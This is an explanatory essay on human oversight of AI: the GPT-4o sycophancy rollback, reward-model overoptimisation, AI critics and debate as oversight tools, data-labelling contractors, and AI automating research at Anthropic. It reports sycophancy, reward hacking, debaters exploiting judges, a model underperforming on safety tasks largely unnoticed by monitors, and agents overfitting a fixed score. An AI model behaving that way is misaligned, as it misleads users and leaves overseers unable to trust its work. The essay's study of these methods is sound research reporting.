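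The release finished on Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Human feedback was abundant in this case, and it steered the model the wrong way. People also corrected the mistake, after looking at how the model behaved and judging it unacceptable. The users who clicked the feedback buttons influenced training but did not decide how their clicks would be used. Testers had noticed something wrong but could not stop the release. OpenAI could have stopped it before launch, but did so only afterward.

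OpenAI reversed the update quickly, partly because the flattery was easy to see once so many people were using the model, and partly because the old version was still available. A subtler fault might have lasted much longer. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is close to Liang and colleagues' diagnosis. Experiments suggest that the users' reaction was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. The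 evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being correct.

### When more training makes the answers worse

A reward model copies raters' judgement imperfectly, so the problem would remain even if that judgement were perfect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model is trained harder to maximise a reward model's score.

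Using human raters would have required an enormous number of ratings, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the large reward model.

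The simplest way to optimise is to have the model write n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. A larger n means more optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues found that

true quality = d × (α − β × d)

where quality starts at 0, α sets how fast it first improves, and β sets how fast the proxy's mistakes eat into the gain. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

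| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy's score rises throughout the table, but true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), here 2, and then falls until the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues developed the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes ln(d), and true quality still rises and then falls.

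That quality falls instead of levelling off suggests that the proxy's errors are not just random noise, and that optimisation is finding the kinds of answer the proxy overrates. Suppose the proxy's score were the true score plus random noise, with the true scores and the noise following bell curves of equal width. The answer with the highest proxy score would then owe part of its score to noise, so only half of each gain would be real, but true quality would still rise.

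Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping the training early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same overoptimization curve for methods such as DPO, which train on preferences directly, and correcting for answer length did not remove it.

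Training on a fixed set of ratings can therefore improve a model only up to a point, after which further training makes it worse by the raters' own standards. The developer can't detect that point from the proxy's score and needs an outside measure that the old ratings can't provide, such as fresh human judgements of the latest answers. It is still unclear how much doubling the number of ratings would delay that point, because Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

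### Giving the evaluator a critic

People can use AI models to help them judge AI output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers had known errors to test for. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

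CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors that ChatGPT made by itself, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's because they deleted some of its false claims.

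The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without a critique did so in 6% of cases. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the results do show that first raters had missed serious errors.

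In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of the CriticGPT researchers, described a test of whether a critic helps people make better decisions rather than just find more bugs. Participants had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". People with a critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

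Leike also described a way to make answers easier to check. On school mathematics problems, training a model only to be correct made its solutions harder for people to judge in 45 seconds. People judged solutions faster and more accurately when the model was also trained to convince a small verifier, while a second model tried to get the same verifier to accept wrong solutions. But the model trained this way solved fewer problems than it could have.

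### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested help with fact-checking. People and an AI fact-checker, both able to search the web, judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. People made the final decision on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

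| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People added something because they were more accurate than the AI on those 280 sentences, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Their accuracy also depended on the kind of help they got. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing only quotations and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and didn't measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

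After more practice, individual raters reached 82.7% across all the sentences with no help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues' figures also imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. No person would have reviewed those sentences, so giving reviewers better help would not catch the mistakes. A developer could send more cases to people, but accuracy would fall because the AI is better than people on most of those cases.

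### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three short rounds. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, so the experiment could show whether debate corrected people's beliefs or merely changed them.

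Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, arguing for an answer that might be right or wrong, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help further.

These are real improvements, but individuals who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right about three-quarters of the time, but they made up only slightly more than a quarter of all judgements.

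Earlier results also vary. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate in their fact-checking task. Their raters could look things up for themselves, which may explain why the debate didn't help.

Debate doesn't reliably help when an AI replaces the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human judges, but the comparison is unfair to them because the experimenters had chosen many of them for their false beliefs. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with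 70.1% for people.

Developers can also use debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe evidence from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback. They also describe a separate experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for the same gap in ability between overseer and model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

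Critics, evidence and debates help a person find errors in an answer, but an answer without obvious errors can still be much worse than what the model could have produced. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

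## What AI companies still buy from people

AI companies appear to be spending much more on human expertise than they did two years ago, even though people often misjudge AI output and models in many experiments improved with few or no human ratings. Most of the money goes through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors, organise their work and sell the results. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these suppliers as labour middlemen. Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and changed its business because AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data.

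### The figures and their sources

The best figures are for Mercor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put the company's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

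Gross revenue is what customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors. About two-thirds of it goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. That would be roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. In November 2025, Mercor was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. So the total paid to contractors has grown along with Mercor's sales.

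It is less clear how many people share it. Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports more than 30,000 contractors for the whole of 2025, which would mean fewer in a typical week if people come and go. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. If both of Mercor's numbers are right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts works in a given week.

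The weekly figure also implies that average pay is modest, since $410 million divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks is about $525 each per week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying another Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. Someone would earn $525 in less than an hour and a half at the attorneys' rate, or in 25 hours at the $21 an hour that Mercor paid people to label Instagram videos for Meta.

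Foody also announced in the post that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Part of the round let employees sell shares, so not all of the money went to the business.

The evidence for Surge's and Scale's revenue is weaker. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) gives 2024 revenue of $870 million for Scale and more than $1 billion for Surge. SiliconANGLE (2025), following a Reuters report that relied on anonymous sources, also puts Surge above $1 billion. Sacra's *Surge AI*, an analyst's profile, estimates $1.2 billion, mostly from about a dozen AI developers. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025 without stating a source.

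| Supplier | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2024 | $870 million | TBPN Digest, source not given |
| Surge | 2024 | $1.0–1.2 billion | Press reports and Sacra's estimate |
| Surge | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Moreau, source not given |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Calculated from the 70% increase |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Financial documents |
| Mercor | October 2026, annualised | $3 billion | Sacra's estimate |

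Mercor's growth does not show that the whole market grew, because customers move between suppliers. OpenAI stopped using Scale after Meta invested $14.3 billion in it, according to TBPN Digest, and that work probably went to Scale's rivals. Without a 2025 figure for Scale, it is hard to say whether total spending rose that year. There is better evidence for 2026, because Mercor's annualised revenue in October was well above what Surge and Scale together took in 2024. An annualised figure multiplies a recent month by twelve, so it would overstate the year's revenue if October was unusually busy, but the gap is more than $900 million.

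### One task, from brief to training

Katya (a pseudonym) is a former freelance journalist who moved into content marketing before AI automated much of that work. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked her about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a contract, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

Katya joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. Managers called the buyer "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. For each task, she wrote a request someone might make of a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Other workers then reviewed the result.

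On a later project, she also had to find requests that the client's model could not handle, which workers call "stumpers". Finding them takes patience, because a model that can pass an advanced physics exam may still give a traveller a route that changes between train lines that do not meet. Mercor allowed her the same time as before for this harder job and paid her $8 an hour less.

The supplier sends finished tasks to the AI company in batches. Katya never learned how the company used hers, but an AI judge can use a checklist like hers as a rubric. The ideal response can serve as an example for a model to imitate or as a reference for writing more rubrics.

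Then the work stops while the AI company finds out whether the batch helped. It may order more, ask for something slightly different, or go to another supplier. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it within the week.

AI companies still buy simple ratings. Katya's second project was to evaluate conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, and journalists in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* were judging whether text was clear, accurate and well structured. But buyers increasingly want specialists, who now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody argues that AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He has a commercial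 interest because he sells rubrics, but the published experiments give his view some support.

Some of this expertise comes from chatbots. One retail specialist had to invent data-analysis tasks that a model would fail, and her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt that they could not answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human. Suppliers forbid this and try to screen it out, but when they miss it, AI companies pay human rates for synthetic data.

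### Simulated workplaces

Suppliers also sell environments in which a model can practise a job. Mercor's version is "world-building". A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers receives email accounts, calendars and a chat system, and role-plays a real team for several days. It may produce a hundred or more documents, including slide decks and forecasts, about a scenario such as a fictional mining company deciding whether to go into data centres. A second team uses these documents to set tasks that the model fails, and writes the rubrics for grading them. One worker came across a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many such worlds.

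Once a simulated world exists, the model can attempt its tasks thousands of times without anyone present. The office software in it can also be artificial. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor's chief executive was already a backer of Deeptune, so the purchase isn't quite an independent judgement of what such environments are worth.

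Environments could reduce the need for Mercor's original business. Some researchers expect them to replace human feedback in some kinds of work, but Mercor says experts will remain irreplaceable in difficult, high-stakes fields such as law.

### Why spending grew when ratings became dispensable

Purchases on this scale show that buyers expect the data to be worth its price, not that models would stop improving without it. A company in a close race will pay for a slight advantage, even one it could manage without.

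AI companies may be spending more on human work partly because each hour of it is now more useful. For example, clinicians can write medical criteria once, and a developer can reuse them to grade any number of answers. This can justify buying more hours and paying more for each. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale and still overtook it.

Demand may also be moving from one field to the next. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics wrote three or four rubrics a week for most of a year. In late 2025, he noticed that the models were getting harder to stump. They found the right papers even when he asked about obscure theories or Indigenous languages. His output fell to about one rubric a week, the project ended, and five months later he had not found another. By then, suppliers were advertising for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.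 Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States that include work nobody has yet evaluated a model on, so demand for specialists could last for years even if no single specialist's job lasts that long.

Alternatively, buyers may be paying people to build their own replacements. A simulated office costs a lot to build but little to reuse, so spending would be high during construction and then fall. SPADE, a self-play system whose model designed its own environments, suggests that AI could also take over some of the construction. But some people might still be needed, because models keep needing harder tasks as they improve.

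All three could be happening at once. They predict different things, though, about what comes next.

| If the main reason is that… | Within one field | Across the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each human hour is worth more | Pay and hours stay high after models improve | Buyers keep returning to the same specialists |
| Demand moves to new fields | Work rises, then dries up | Spending holds until new fields run short |
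| Buyers are building substitutes | Human hours per environment fall | Money shifts from contractors to software |

The linguist's experience counts against the first row, at least in his field, and fits either of the others. Mercor's forecasts fit the third somewhat better. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor reportedly expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue, down from about two-thirds. But selling more profitable services to ordinary businesses would also raise the margin, and Mercor expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Total payments to contractors would still rise if revenue grew by more than about half. Mercor gave investors these projections while it was raising money.

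AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. A company could train two copies of a model, leave the past year's expert data out of one, and compare them on professional work that neither had practised. R-Few, the self-play system that used a few human examples, was a small version of this test, but it covered only mathematics and general reasoning. If the copy trained without the expert data did much worse at, say, contract law, that would be good evidence that human input is still a bottleneck there. The evidence would be stronger if the gap remained after the company had spent what the data cost on extra computation for that copy.

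### Who could refuse

A pay cut at Mercor in November 2025 came close to testing its workers' bargaining power. The company ended a project in which about 5,000 people labelled Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Mercor said the new project offered steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. The new project's Slack had no support channels, and workers could no longer message one another privately. They protested in the remaining channels and on Reddit, where Mercor's moderators quickly deleted complaints from the official forum. Thousands joined the new project anyway, including some who lived in states where $16 was below the minimum wage.

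Katya turned the job down and applied to work in a coffee shop. Her refusal did Mercor no harm because the company had plenty of other people to call on. She had applied for dozens of its projects and got three. An AI interviewer can screen applicants at almost no cost, and contractors earn nothing while they wait, so a supplier has little reason to stop recruiting. Highly qualified people don't have much more job security. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in Longreads that she was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as it can when projects change.

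Secrecy also makes a boycott harder. Workers know most projects only by a code name, and those who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. A worker who objects to a particular AI company therefore can't be sure of avoiding it. Workers also can't easily cite past projects when asking for a better rate. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks this secrecy holds down pay and keeps workers from forming unions or starting their own companies.

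Specialists with rare knowledge have more room to negotiate, as the $400 rate suggests. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) treats professional AI training as a clear case of AI creating new work, but questions in its title whether the highest rates can last. The linguist's advantage lasted about a year. To use such an advantage to control AI improvement, the few experts in a subject would have to refuse the work together, before handing over what they know and without being sure who was buying.

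The workers' most organised resistance has been in court. Within six months, they filed three class actions against Mercor, and Surge and Scale have faced similar suits. The plaintiffs argue that the companies control their work so closely that they should count as employees. If they win, they could gain overtime pay. They could also find it easier to unionise, because American labour law protects organising by employees but not by independent contractors. Glenn Danas, a partner at the firm suing Mercor, thinks organising would still be harder for them than for Uber's drivers, who have to be in the city they serve, because a data supplier can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay.

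The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks workers may need union-like bodies that own data collectively, so that companies can't buy from whoever sells first and cheapest. His idea is close to Vincent's proposal for collective bargaining over information. Such bodies would address the price of the data more directly than its use, but they could in principle refuse to sell.

The suppliers themselves might refuse to sell this data, but they compete for contracts with the half a dozen or so AI companies that buy it in bulk. So far, the notable refusals have come from buyers. OpenAI dropped Scale, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. Mercor's revenue kept growing without Meta. The suspension gives some idea of what a supplier's refusal would do. Meta lost access to Mercor's experts overnight, but it could take its business to Surge, Handshake, or to Scale,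 in which it had invested.

A government that wanted to deny expert data to a rival country would have similar trouble. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients. China also has its own suppliers, one of which reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Those orders equal about 5% of Mercor's revenue for half a year, so Chinese developers might feel the loss of American suppliers at first. But China has lawyers and doctors to recruit, and rubrics are text files, which are much harder to stop at a border than chips.

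### Being needed without having a say

Even if the experts formed a strong union and won better pay, they might not influence what the models do. Coyne's three roles for annotators help explain why: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, or holding authority.

A developer's methods often show which role it wants annotators to play. If it tests them against reference answers that its own staff wrote, it is asking them to apply the staff's judgement to more cases. Much of Katya's work looks like this. She followed a client's instructions, other workers checked the result, and people who missed the targets lost their place.

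The $400 attorney is closer to the second role, since the developer is paying for knowledge it lacks. On Coyne's account, a developer that ignored good evidence would be irrational. But evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something, and the developer still decides how to act on it. For example, a doctor's rubric can establish that a dose is dangerous, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all.

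Authority, by contrast, depends on who the annotators are, not on whether they are right. Coyne thinks a random or representative group could have authority, much as a small legislature does. Its decisions would give the developer reasons to act even when the developer disagrees. One objection is that annotators answer to the company and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. An AI company could likewise draw a panel from the public, ask it what a model should refuse to do and commit in advance to following its answer.

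Suppliers of experts look for rare knowledge instead of a cross-section of the public, conceal the client and can end the work at any time. Paying the experts more would not give them authority over how a model behaves; they would still only be providing evidence. A union could bargain for a binding vote on the model's behavior, but workers are now seeking employee status in court, which is a different demand.

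## Records of AI doing AI research

Employees of AI companies make many of the decisions that outside experts cannot, including which experiments to run, what the results show and which code changes to approve. If only people could do this work, these employees would have far more power over AI improvement than any contractor. Evidence published in 2026, much of it from inside Anthropic, gives some idea of how much of the work still needs them.

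### Writing code and reviewing it

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

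In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

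As Claude writes more code, people have more to review. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, and expects it to limit AI development if people cannot keep up. The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share of work at the old speed + share made faster / its speed-up)

Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review takes up most of that time. The work as a whole is then about 3.6 times faster. Even if writing took no time, it would be only five times faster.

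Anthropic could remove this limit by no longer requiring people to review the code. A Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer clearly adds something. But the test did not measure how many of the bugs that people catch Claude would miss, which matters more for deciding whether it can replace them.

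### The 129 detours

Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested this using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a step that led the work off course before it recovered.

Several Claude models saw the work in a research session up to the point where the researcher chose a next step, and each suggested its own. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

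This comparison favored the model, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody carried out the model's suggestion to see whether it would have worked.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If q is the share of a researcher's steps that are detours, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, then

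model's overall win rate = 0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

Mythos Preview's win rate reaches 50% when q, the share of the time the researchers went wrong, is about 0.68. It would have made better choices than the researchers overall only if q were higher than that. If the researchers went wrong a quarter of the time, its win rate would have been 31%.

The comparison between models is fairer because both faced the same 129 moments. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A model that usually makes worse choices than a researcher could still be useful when the researcher is stuck and can recognise a good suggestion.

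### Research with a score to beat

Claude does much better when people have already decided how to measure success. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating these figures as gains in real training speed.

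In April 2026, Anthropic also published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for human control because people may have to supervise models more capable than they are.

The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. Anthropic measured their progress as

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

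The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem, but they cost only about $22.50 an hour and could work in parallel.

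People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents found methods that suited this particular set-up, as models in training often do when they have a fixed reward to maximise. Somebody still had to try the method on larger models to discover the problem.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving?

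A company could automate many such projects without improving its models any faster if the projects did not matter much. METR looked for an effect on overall progress at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

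The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

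METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but says this is substantially uncertain. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls METR's report "commissioned" by Anthropic, but METR says it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The redactions are a bigger problem for readers because, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, they include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

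METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train the models, does not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research work and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Doubling the work alone would raise progress by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once he counts the growth in research compute. But Anthropic may have needed the extra compute because AI was producing more ideas to test. In either case, a regulator could restrict research compute, and Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the argument for doing so.

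*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread that is still running, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same method a year later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about why the faster pace has continued, which is also the question where the redacted evidence matters most.

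Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR weighed the limits that human judgement might impose.

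In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why a large gain in labour gives a smaller gain in progress

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more, because, as Cotra explains, models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. Suppose they used to gain 10 points a year on some index, 6 from better methods and 4 from more compute. To gain 20 points with the same growth in compute, the company would need 16 points from better methods, about 2.7 times as many as before.

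Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so 2.7 times as much progress takes about seven times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times today, because people find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, though such estimates can be too high.

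By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in labour is possible only if the work that people still do at their old speed used to take no more than a tenth of their time. Anthropic's essay similarly describes people concentrating on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets direction. If setting direction took 5% of the original time and could not be sped up, the gain in labour could still reach twentyfold.

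In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark tests the last two. On each of eight open-ended problems in AI development, the model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. This prevented a model from winning just because it was a better programmer. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

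The main measure is how much computation a model needs to match a human expert. If the expert reaches a score after 20 chip-hours and the model reaches the same score after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

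The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated in this way. Both trends are possible if scores level off as a run goes on, because a slightly better score can then represent a large saving in computation. That saving would matter to a company short of chips, but it does not mean that the models' final discoveries are improving at the same rate.

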